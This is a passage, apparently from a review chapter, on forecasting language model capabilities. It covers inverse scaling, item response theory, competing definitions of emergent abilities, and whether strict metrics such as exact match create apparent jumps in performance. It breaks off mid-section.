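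*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extended the approach by varying the number of attempts, k, and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. A problem with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Changing k changed both the fitted exponent and how predictable the score was, so a claim about either is incomplete without the value of k.

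### Trends that reverse

In the formula that Gadre and colleagues used, lower loss always means lower error, but some tasks don't follow this pattern. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They collected 11 datasets and suggested flaws in the training objective and data as possible causes. Because contestants searched specifically for such tasks, the contest shows that inverse scaling exists but not how common it is.

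Some of the reversals did not last. The original tests used models with up to 280 billion parameters. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) repeated them with PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters and five times as much training compute. Four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling and one improved with scale. On the other six, performance fell as models grew and then rose at larger sizes, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. GPT-4 later did well on Hindsight Neglect, a contest task about whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger.

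Extrapolating from smaller models can make forecasts too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. On six tasks, extending the downward trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline for the largest models. McKenzie and colleagues also report the opposite pattern, in which performance rises and then falls, so steady improvement in small models doesn't guarantee that larger ones will keep improving.

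Newer models show inverse scaling too. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares models from several developers and reports that small models averaged 66.1 percent on a group of problems, while large models averaged 41.5 percent. But this group contains only the problems that the paper labels inverse, so small models were bound to score higher on it.

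### Methods from educational testing

A forecast of task scores also requires a lot of testing, because researchers have to run every small model on every question. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, reduce this cost with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty z. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

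1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − z)))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50 percent chance at difficulty 1 and a 27 percent chance at difficulty 2. A more flexible version of the formula multiplies θ − z (ability minus difficulty) by a number that describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

Truong and colleagues first estimate the questions' difficulties from the answers of existing models. To test a new model, they choose each question to be as informative as possible given the model's answers so far. A question that the model will almost certainly get right or wrong adds little information about its ability. They found that ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. To forecast a larger model's score, they extend that line to estimate its ability, calculate its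 chance of answering each question correctly, and average those chances.

They also record the probability that the model gives to the right option, which carries more information than whether the answer was right or wrong. In the simplest form of the method, a probability of 0.73 corresponds to a gap of 1 between ability and difficulty, while a single right answer is compatible with almost any gap. In simulations with little noise, two models were enough to estimate the difficulties accurately, compared with at least 64 when the data were only right or wrong.

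The main test used 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks and 6,612 checkpoints of DataDecide models, which have up to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 25 different data mixtures. Truong and colleagues used five mixtures to estimate the questions' difficulty, then tried to predict from smaller models how the other 20 would rank at 1 billion parameters. They asked 50 questions per benchmark and measured the share of mixture pairs that the forecast put in the right order.

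On ARC-Easy, ARC Challenge and MMLU, the method did about as well as the best conventional one, a two-step forecast of the right answer's probability. It did better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA. It found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande, where nearly all the questions are about equally hard and so are little help in measuring differences in ability. Ranking mixtures correctly is easier than predicting their scores. Magnusson and colleagues had found that comparing small models, without extrapolation, chose the best mixture at least as well as scaling laws did. The main comparison of six methods does not include that baseline.

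The reduction in test questions is large but easy to overstate. Truong and colleagues give it as 99.9 percent, which compares 50 questions with the total for all ten benchmarks. Fifty questions on each of the ten benchmarks is 500, a reduction of 98.7 percent. Stanford HAI's article *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) describes the work as reducing training demands, but the method reduces only the number of test questions. Developers still have to train the small models, and someone has to collect the answers used to set the questions' difficulties.

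Ability estimates also carried over from easier questions to harder ones. Truong and colleagues estimated a model's ability on ARC-Easy and used it to predict the model's curve on ARC Challenge without using its answers to that benchmark. But they needed other models' answers to know how difficult the ARC Challenge questions were, and they acknowledge that this requirement limits the method to established benchmarks. In a smaller experiment on repeated attempts, they removed questions that models almost never solved, because those questions can't distinguish between models. Like the 15 hardest HumanEval problems, such questions give the method little information until some model starts to solve them.

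## What makes an ability emergent?

Researchers often call an ability emergent when every small model fails a question and a larger model succeeds. In such cases, forecasters have no trend in the small models' scores to extend. But researchers use the word in at least five ways, and evidence that an ability is emergent in one sense may not show that it is emergent in another.

### Five meanings of the word

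Three-digit addition shows how the meanings of "emergent" differ. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores of 1 percent for the version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent for the one with 13 billion and 80 percent for the one with 175 billion.

The 2022 definition (absent in smaller models, present in larger ones) leaves open what counts as absent. Three-digit addition has 1,799 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 0.06 percent of the time, and even a score of 1 percent is above chance. Wei and colleagues say the ability emerges at 13 billion parameters, where the score is 8 percent, but Krakauer and colleagues call that a slight improvement and put the jump at 175 billion. The training method also matters. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues cite, training LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps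 of eight-digit addition helped even those with only 40 million parameters. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) defines the threshold by loss instead of size. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) find the 2022 definition far too broad because it would make every human ability emergent, including speech, which children take years to learn.

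Many people also expect an emergent ability to appear suddenly. Between GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions, training compute grew about 14-fold and the addition score rose by 72 points. GPT-3 has no version in between, so these scores can't show whether the rise was abrupt or spread across that increase in compute.

A rise can also be emergent in the sense that it was not predicted from smaller models' scores. A straight line through the two smaller models' scores, plotted against the logarithm of compute, gives 36 percent for the largest model, less than half its actual score. A different curve might have come closer, so "unpredicted" always refers to a particular method and particular data. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* gives an example from four-digit addition, with training sets of increasing size. The curve bent at a size of about 415, and the paper's formula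 extrapolated accurately only when the fit included runs beyond the bend, with sizes of at least 720.

In other papers, an emergent ability is one that nobody explicitly trained the model to have, such as legal or analogical reasoning. This is hard to establish for addition, because a model that learns to predict web text gets some practice from any sums in the text. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a model could have seen many of the answers. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that learning to predict human text should not produce abilities unknown to humans, even among those nobody trained for, because human abilities are enough to understand such text. That argument does not cover models that also learn by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

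In complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, "emergence" refers to a new higher-level organisation that allows a simpler description of the system. This organisation does not have to appear suddenly.

### How researchers identified cases in 2022

The best-known lists of emergent abilities date from 2022, and the largest model they cover is PaLM. These lists are now mainly of historical interest, but people still cite them as evidence.

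Wei and colleagues plotted scores against training compute and looked for a flat stretch near chance followed by a rise to well above it. For BIG-Bench, two of them sorted all 210 tasks by hand. They acknowledged that "near-random" was a matter of judgement and thought any fixed rule would only build in the same judgement. They listed 67 tasks as emergent, 25 with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. Another 58 improved smoothly, 45 stayed at chance for every model, and 40 fitted none of these groups.

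Arithmetic tasks appear in all four groups. "Modified arithmetic", the task behind their best-known graph, is on the emergent list. Five versions of "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, "multistep arithmetic" stayed flat, and the task named "arithmetic" fitted none of the other three groups because performance rose at about 1 billion parameters. Anyone claiming that arithmetic is emergent therefore needs to name the task and its format.

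BIG-Bench's developers used formulas instead. Take the scores in order of model size and let R be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest comes first. Then

breakthroughness = R / √(median squared change between neighbouring models)

linearity = R / √(mean squared change between neighbouring models)

A single large jump raises the mean much more than the median, so it produces high breakthroughness and low linearity. For the three addition scores (1, 8 and 80), both measures equal 1.5, because the median of two changes is also their mean. Adding four smaller models that score zero raises breakthroughness to 113 and linearity only to 2.7. Adding a fifth makes breakthroughness infinite, because the median change is then zero. Breakthroughness therefore depends heavily on how many failing models the researchers include.

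Whether an ability appears emergent also depends on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, applied both measures to small transformers trained on a counting task. With the same data and settings, one random seed produced a breakthrough and another a nearly linear trend.

The two methods can give different results for the same task. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, BIG-Bench's developers found high breakthroughness in a task about identifying chemical elements. But Wei and colleagues listed the same task as improving smoothly.

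### The complexity-science account

Krakauer and colleagues argue that a jump in accuracy does not establish emergence in the older scientific sense. Their standard example of that sense is a fluid. Predicting its flow from individual molecules would require the position and momentum of every one, but fluid dynamics uses only a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. Once those are known, details about single molecules add almost nothing to the prediction, so they say the bulk quantities "screen off" the molecules.

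A benchmark score cannot show that anything similar has happened inside a network. This matters more for language models than for fluids. Molecules in a fluid follow simple rules that nobody tuned, and Krakauer and colleagues call the resulting order "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system because training adjusts all its parameters to fit a huge body of human text. Training may therefore have built the ability piece by piece, as a programmer would. A program's performance can also jump suddenly when the programmer adds the final control loop, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call that jump emergent.

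They also doubt the popular comparison with phase transitions such as boiling. Temperature is a single quantity that an experimenter can raise, while "scale" covers billions of interdependent parameters and a large, varied body of text.

The evidence they ask for is a small set of variables inside the network that explains or predicts the behaviour without reference to individual weights. For addition, these might be the digits and the carries. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

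- Adding more components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- The organisation changes rapidly at some point, as in a phase transition.
- The model compresses information and uses the compressed form.
- It develops new basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
- What it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

One of their candidate cases, OthelloGPT, involved no scaling. This transformer, trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board. They still consider the case unproven, partly because the evidence that the network relies on this representation is weak. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* adopts their standard and reports that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against it. The standard is somewhat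 loose, since it doesn't specify how many conditions must hold or how much simpler the new description must be.

Others would apply the word more freely. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, holds that these abilities are emergent because they belong to the whole network and not to any one neuron. The physicist McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property as one that the parts of a system lack, and notes that nobody has established whether such a property must also be sudden or unpredictable. On either view, almost everything a language model can do is emergent, since a single artificial neuron can't, for example, add three-digit numbers. This broad usage may describe neural networks fairly, but it doesn't help predict which ability will appear next.

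### In-context learning as an explanation

Many of the 2022 results came from few-shot prompts, which show the model a few solved examples before the question. In 2024, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues proposed that in-context learning, the ability to use such examples, accounts for many supposedly emergent abilities. As Krakauer and colleagues summarise the proposal, larger models become predictably better at using examples and gain more from instruction tuning, which is further training in following instructions.

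Lu and colleagues tested models without examples in the prompt and compared instruction-tuned models with untuned ones. If a model has an ability independently of in-context learning, that ability should remain without prompt examples or instruction tuning. They concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities they tested were generally absent under those conditions.

However, removing the examples also removes information about the task. A model given only "347 + 285 =" may be able to add but continue the text in some other way. Prompts that show the right format with wrong sums would help separate the two explanations.

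In-context learning also doesn't explain why different tasks emerge at different sizes. Wei and colleagues found that three-digit addition and subtraction emerged at 13 billion parameters and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion, although GPT-3 received examples for both. Something specific to longer calculations must contribute. The model size at which instruction tuning helps also varies. In one study they cite, it hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones, but another team soon got it to work in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

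Even if the proposal is right, small GPT-3 models still could not do three-digit addition from examples, and the largest could. The proposal mainly challenges the idea that the largest model acquired a separate new skill. It could also make such abilities easier to forecast, but only if someone measured how in-context learning improves with model size and how that improvement affects the score on each task.

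### Can a claim of emergence be wrong?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin divide the scaling hypothesis into two claims. The weak version is that loss on held-out data falls as a power law of compute, which they consider falsifiable because the loss could stop falling. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They consider this unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

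The weak version is harder to refute than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin suggest. A power law with an irreducible loss also flattens, so a flattening curve refutes the weak version only if someone stated the irreducible loss and the exponent in advance. They do give a range for the exponent, from 0.1 to 0.35 (ignoring the minus sign), but the 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for compute is already outside it.

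Their objection to the strong version is sound. One success can confirm the claim that some ability will appear at some larger scale, but no number of failures can refute it, because the ability might still appear at the next scale up. Wei and colleagues came closer to a testable claim by naming the 45 flat BIG-Bench tasks as candidates for future emergence, but they gave no scale, so a task that remains flat does not count against their claim.

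A dated forecast of a named ability would not be open to the objection. Suppose someone who had seen only the GPT-3 versions up to 6 billion parameters had written, before the 175-billion-parameter version existed, that the larger model would get at least half of 1,000 new three-digit sums exactly right. A score of 80 percent would have confirmed the forecast, and a score of 30 percent would have refuted it.

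Rushing and Gomez-Lavin treat unpredictability as part of what emergence means, so correctly forecasting an ability would show that it was not emergent. The definition used by Wei and colleagues avoids this result because it rules out only prediction by simply extrapolating smaller models' performance. A forecaster who relied on something else, such as knowledge of how the network adds numbers, could correctly predict an ability that is still emergent in their sense.

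One failed forecast would not refute the strong version, because its supporters could point to other abilities. Testing the general claim requires a forecast about a group of tasks, for example that at least 15 of the 45 flat tasks will rise 10 points above chance in a model with ten times PaLM's training compute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend registering predictions in advance and using several metrics. They also warn that a test may not measure the ability it is supposed to measure, as when commentators give language models IQ scores. Three-digit addition largely avoids this problem because doing the sums is the ability in question.

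### Three-digit addition under each meaning

| Meaning of "emergent" | Would support it | Would refute it | Three-digit addition in GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent in small models, present in large ones | With the same prompts and new items, small models score at chance and large ones well above it | Small models also score well above chance | Supported if 1 percent counts as absent |
| Sharp rise with scale | Many closely spaced models, each trained with several seeds, show the rise within a narrow range | Models of intermediate size fill in a gradual curve | Undecided, because no version lies between 13 and 175 billion parameters |
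| Not predicted by smaller models | Forecasts registered from smaller models' scores miss the larger model's score | Such a forecast lands within its stated margin | Supported against a straight-line forecast (36 percent predicted, 80 percent observed), but open for other methods |
| Nobody trained for it | The model solves new items, and its training included no practice at the task | The training data contain many such sums, or a training stage teaches addition | Doubtful, because web text contains sums |
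| New organisation with a simpler description | A few internal variables, such as digits and carries, predict the answers, and altering them changes the answers as expected | The answers come from many unrelated shortcuts that no simpler description captures | Undecided, because scores alone cannot show it |

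## How can the choice of metric create a jump?

GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 percent between two neighbouring versions. The metric was exact match, which gives no partial credit. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that strict metrics like this one can make gradual improvement look like a jump. Researchers still debate their argument.

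### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p^10.

| Relative model size | Chance of getting one token right (p) | Exact match (p^10) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.107 | 2 |
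| 43 | 0.9 | 0.349 | 1 |
| 183 | 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.5 |

The model sizes assume that the loss on each token, −ln p, falls as a power law with an invented exponent of 0.5. For an answer of T tokens, the general formulas that Schaeffer and colleagues use are equivalent to

p = exp(−(c/N)^a)

exact match = p^T = exp(−T × (c/N)^a)

Here N is the model size, a is the exponent, and c is the size at which the loss per token would be 1.

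These curves have no breaks, but exact match is far more sensitive to p when p is high. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.02 percentage points to exact match, while raising p from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 4 points. A model a tenth the size of the smallest one in the table would get the whole answer right about three times in ten billion attempts. Researchers who tested only that model and the smallest and largest in the table would see scores of 0, 0.1 and 60 percent, and could easily conclude that the largest model had suddenly acquired a new ability.

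The last column of the table corresponds to token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. If all the errors are replacements, the average distance is T × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

A cutoff can also produce a steep curve. Zhao describes a benchmark that counts an item as a success when a continuous score exceeds a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 1 and the average score rises from 0.8 to 1.2 as models grow. If scores on individual items follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the success rate rises from 2 to 98 percent. With a standard deviation of 1, it rises only from 42 to 58 percent. The steepness therefore depends on how much scores vary across items as well as on the cutoff.

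### Why independent errors matter

Without independence, the average chance p of getting a token right does not determine exact match. When p is 0.9 for ten-token answers, independence gives an exact match of 0.349. If the model instead gets either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, exact match is 0.9 and rises no faster than p. If every answer contains exactly one wrong token, exact match is zero, even though p is still 0.9.

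The formula also fails when items differ in difficulty. If p is 1 on half the items and 0.8 on the other half, the average is again 0.9, but exact match is 0.554.

In arithmetic, one missing skill can cause several errors. A model that adds 4,567 and 3,789 without carrying gets 7,246 instead of 8,356, so three of the four digits are wrong. If a larger model learned to carry, it would get all three right at once. Edit distance would fall from 3 to 0, so switching to this more lenient metric would not remove the jump.

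Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but they defend assuming independence because it gives curves that resemble the published ones. They also found that GPT-3's accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This supports using the approximation on arithmetic well.

The approximation is harder to apply to tasks with many acceptable answers. A programming problem usually has several working solutions, so the probability of one reference solution is not the probability of success. Slides by the ReFORM Reading Group, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), question whether many of the abilities people care about depend smoothly on single-token probabilities.

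### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first rescored arithmetic by the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered access to, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When the researchers scored the same answers by edit distance, performance improved gradually.

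Because the answers were identical, only the scoring can explain the difference between the two curves. But four models are too few to establish that the gradual curve is smooth. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, and a real break could lie anywhere between those two sizes.

The researchers could not query most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities, so they next analysed published BIG-Bench scores. They reasoned that if the abilities were real, the jumps should appear under all reasonable metrics. They searched for jumps with BIG-Bench's breakthroughness formula and found possible emergence under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics. In a separate list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92 percent of cases appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

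The 92 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics. If most of its scores came from them, most jumps would appear under them even if the metric had no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also questions their criterion for emergence, a breakthroughness of 100. GPT-3's addition scores reach 100 only when the calculation includes several additional smaller models that score zero.

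Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps may be due to chance, because BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search. They estimate about a million combinations, but their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families give 88,000. That is still enough for some striking curves to arise by chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compared two metrics directly on LaMDA, whose outputs were available. It took tasks with an apparent jump under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

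Finally, they tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden new abilities. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on small photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, performance rose abruptly for some cutoffs. They got similar results with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if the network classified every character in a group correctly.

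The image experiments prove that the choice of metric alone can create a jump. They don't show that it created any particular jump in a language model, because the researchers picked metrics and cutoffs that would produce one. The GPT-3 experiment is better evidence of whether the metric caused a jump in a language model.

### When zero means too few questions

A small test can also make gradual improvement look sudden. A test with 100 items can't record a score between 0 and 1 percent. If a model's true accuracy is 0.1 percent, the chance that it gets all 100 wrong is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. The same model would score zero on about 37 percent of tests with 1,000 items and 5 percent of tests with 3,000. Even a model with a true accuracy of 3 percent would score zero on 100 items about one time in twenty, so a zero is weak evidence against even that accuracy.

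A test with too few questions can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly, even with the same metric. Schaeffer and colleagues kept exact match but generated more arithmetic questions. Every GPT-3 model then scored above chance, and accuracy improved smoothly with size. The small models had therefore scored zero earlier because the test had too few questions to detect their weak ability.

Adding questions to the test does not make the curve less steep. In the ten-token example, a very large test would show that the smallest model scores 0.1 percent instead of 0, but the largest would still score 60 percent. The larger test mainly helps forecasters, who can fit a trend to 0.1 and 10.7 percent but not to two zeros.

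### Sampling until a model succeeds

Another way to measure a low success rate is to let the model try the same question many times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues use a method called PassUntil, which draws random answers to a question until r of them pass, then divides r by the total number of attempts. If r is 1 and the first success comes on attempt 5,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 5,000. They usually set r to 1 or 2 and stop after about 100,000 attempts if the model has not succeeded by then.

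They prove that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, the success rate that makes the observed result most probable. But when r is this small, the estimate is too high on average because early lucky successes have a large effect. If the true rate is 1 percent and r is 1, the estimates average about 4.7 percent. When r is at least 2, using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead would remove this bias.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mix of code and text. Some of the small models had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and the rates rose steadily with model size. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the largest model's success rate. They fitted one curve to the average for the whole test, and also tried fitting each question separately, using the loss on correct answers.

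| Test | Training data | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

In the best-known result, shown in the first row, the forecast from separate questions was off by 0.05 percent of the actual rate. On Emoji Movie, a task that researchers often cite as emergent, the same method was off by 19 percent. Both are useful forecasts of a score that an ordinary test might have recorded as zero. But the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts over a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

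PassUntil also offers a way to test the formula for exact match. Taking the negative logarithm of that formula gives T × (c/N)^a, and taking the logarithm again gives

ln(−ln(exact match)) = ln T + a × ln c − a × ln N

Plotted against ln N, this is a straight line, and the length of the answer affects only its height. A bend therefore means that an assumption behind the simple formula is wrong, such as independence or a single power law.

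Hu and colleagues looked for such bends in eight BIG-Bench tasks that require models to follow unusual patterns in the prompt. On five, the line bent toward faster improvement. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed every attempt, so some points were missing. Each task had only 20 test questions, but the five bends are evidence that strict scoring of steadily improving tokens doesn't explain every steep rise. A formula that assumes two internal mechanisms fitted these curves better, although Hu and colleagues call their test of that explanation superficial.

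The method works only when random guessing almost never succeeds. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guesses are right a quarter of the time, which obscures any small ability. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a model with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 needs 100,000 attempts on average for each success.

### Is the strict metric the one that matters?

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergence, replied to the metric argument in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). He writes that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and of little help. If exact match measures what users need, a jump in exact match matters even when another metric rises smoothly.

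Schaeffer and colleagues accept part of this, since they say the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. Hu and colleagues go further and reject switching to a smoother metric, because that leaves the rise in the original one unexplained. They measure exact success more finely instead. A commenter on a 2023 LessWrong post about the mirage paper makes a related point, quoting an older remark that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity (a measure calculated from loss) on a standard collection of text.

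Wei also doubted that a smoother metric would have allowed anyone to predict the jump. The 2022 paper had shown that loss on some tasks improved while accuracy stayed near chance, but its researchers could not use this to predict when accuracy would rise. Wei considered such prediction an open question and said a smooth metric would be very valuable if it made it possible. Schaeffer and colleagues did not settle the question, because they rescored existing answers and did not forecast a larger model's score.

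Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 and those of Hu and colleagues show that results from small models can sometimes be used to predict a larger model's score on a strict metric. For longer extrapolations, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who predicted loss on one dataset from loss on another at up to about twenty times the training compute. That helps with Wei's problem, but forecasters still have to convert the predicted loss into a task score, and Lourie and colleagues found that this conversion often fails for single tasks.

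Wei also objects that some jumps persist under more lenient scoring. On a BIG-Bench task of writing English in phonetic symbols, even the loss curve bends sharply at a certain scale. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives two more examples of breaks under continuous metrics, periodic elements and French–English translation. These cases show that the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump, although they come from published curves with few model sizes.

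### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues make a different case in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models not by size but by their loss in pre-training, the main stage of training on text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on 12 datasets.

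On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On four others, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The rise began at about the same loss for models of all three sizes.

To test whether the metric was responsible, the researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold, but the Brier score began to improve earlier.

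Du and colleagues argue that the early improvement in the Brier score was not progress on the task. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores much better even though both ignore the question. Du and colleagues therefore count only a score below 0.75 as evidence of ability, and models reached that level only once their loss had passed the threshold.

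Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. If those scores were averaged over the answer options, as they suspect, guessing would give 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest LaMDA model beat these values. The smooth curves would then mostly show smaller models becoming less wrong than a confident guesser while still doing no better than chance. This is a serious objection to the LaMDA result, but it depends on Du and colleagues being right about how the scores were calculated, and it doesn't affect the rescoring of GPT-3's arithmetic.

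Du and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a threshold than for a jump, because scores climbed gradually after the loss reached 2.2. They used continuous metrics on only two of the four datasets. The GSM8K results rely on exact match, which could have missed a weak ability. On MMLU, the threshold might partly mark when models learn to answer with a letter, which Zhao and colleagues associate with jumps on that test. But scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, so the answer format can't be the whole explanation.

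A developer who knows the loss at which a task begins to improve can forecast when that will happen. If the threshold is 2.2, for example, the illustrative scaling law L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 puts it at about 340 million parameters. But a developer whose models all had a loss above 2.2 would not know the threshold, or that there was one. The threshold also applies only to this tokenizer and mixture of text. Perhaps because the result can support either side, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* presents it as strengthening the case that Schaeffer and colleagues made, while Du and colleagues offer it as evidence against them.

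Newer experiments support parts of the finding. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models had to recognise a sequence from earlier in the prompt and continue it. Larger models acquired this ability after fewer training examples, but models of every size did so at a loss of about 0.065. A related ability began to appear at a loss slightly above 0.1, so the two abilities had different thresholds even within one experiment.

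Other studies have looked for abrupt changes during training using continuous metrics. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether the choice of metric could explain the abrupt switches in behaviour it observed. The switches remained when the researchers measured the difference between the probabilities of right and wrong answers, while performance on ten common datasets stayed stable. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of generated text, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. Zhao and colleagues found that models differing only in their random seed still formed separate groups of successes and failures under a continuous error measure.

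These studies show that strict scoring does not cause every abrupt change. But most of them concern changes within a training run, and a model can learn something suddenly during training even if final scores rise smoothly with model size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all.

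### Any curve can be straightened

A more general objection is that rescaling can make any steadily rising curve straight or steep. In the ten-token example, two logarithms turn the steep exact-match curve into a straight line. Conversely, requiring 100 correct tokens instead of one turns p values of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into exact-match scores of 0.00003, 0.37 and 0.90. Anyone who has seen all the scores can therefore find a smooth version of such a curve.

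Critics add that researchers chose accuracy before anyone was studying these jumps, but turned to edit distance after a jump had appeared. However, edit distance gives partial credit, which is common in testing, and the Brier score comes from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, so neither metric was invented to make jumps disappear.

Some critics also suspected that the horizontal axis created the jumps, because graphs of emergent abilities usually show model size or compute on a logarithmic scale. Wei redrew one graph with a linear scale and still found a sharp rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also argued that a logarithmic scale is reasonable because developers usually increase model size by a multiple.

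A rescaling is informative when researchers can choose it from the task itself, before they see the larger model's score. Suppose they know that an answer has ten tokens and have tested only the two smallest models in the first table. Extending the power law in the loss per token gives a predicted p of 0.933 for a model 100 times the size of the smallest, and so a predicted exact match of 0.933^10, or about 50 percent. Extending a straight line through the two exact-match scores, plotted against the logarithm of size, gives a prediction of 22 percent. Training the larger model would test both forecasts. A score near 50 percent would be much better evidence for the metric explanation than a smooth curve drawn afterwards.

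### Shape, forecasts and use

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that researchers' analysis created some of the reported jumps. They explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Much of the dispute comes from treating this explanation of a curve's shape as if it also answered whether anyone could have predicted the rise and whether the rise mattered.

The formula p^10 can fully explain why exact match rises from 0.1 to 60 percent while per-token accuracy, p, rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Researchers could have used it to forecast that rise only if the smaller models' values of p followed a trend that continued and their errors remained close to independent. Someone who needs all ten tokens to be right would almost never get a correct answer from the smallest model, but would get one more than half the time from the largest.

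## What would show that a jump is real?

Claims about emergent abilities compare models of different sizes, so a jump within a single training run is not enough to support them.

### Jumps during training and jumps across sizes

Suppose that a model fails a task until some point in its training and always succeeds from then on. The smallest model reaches that point after 100,000 steps, and each doubling of model size halves the number of steps. These invented numbers give the following scores:

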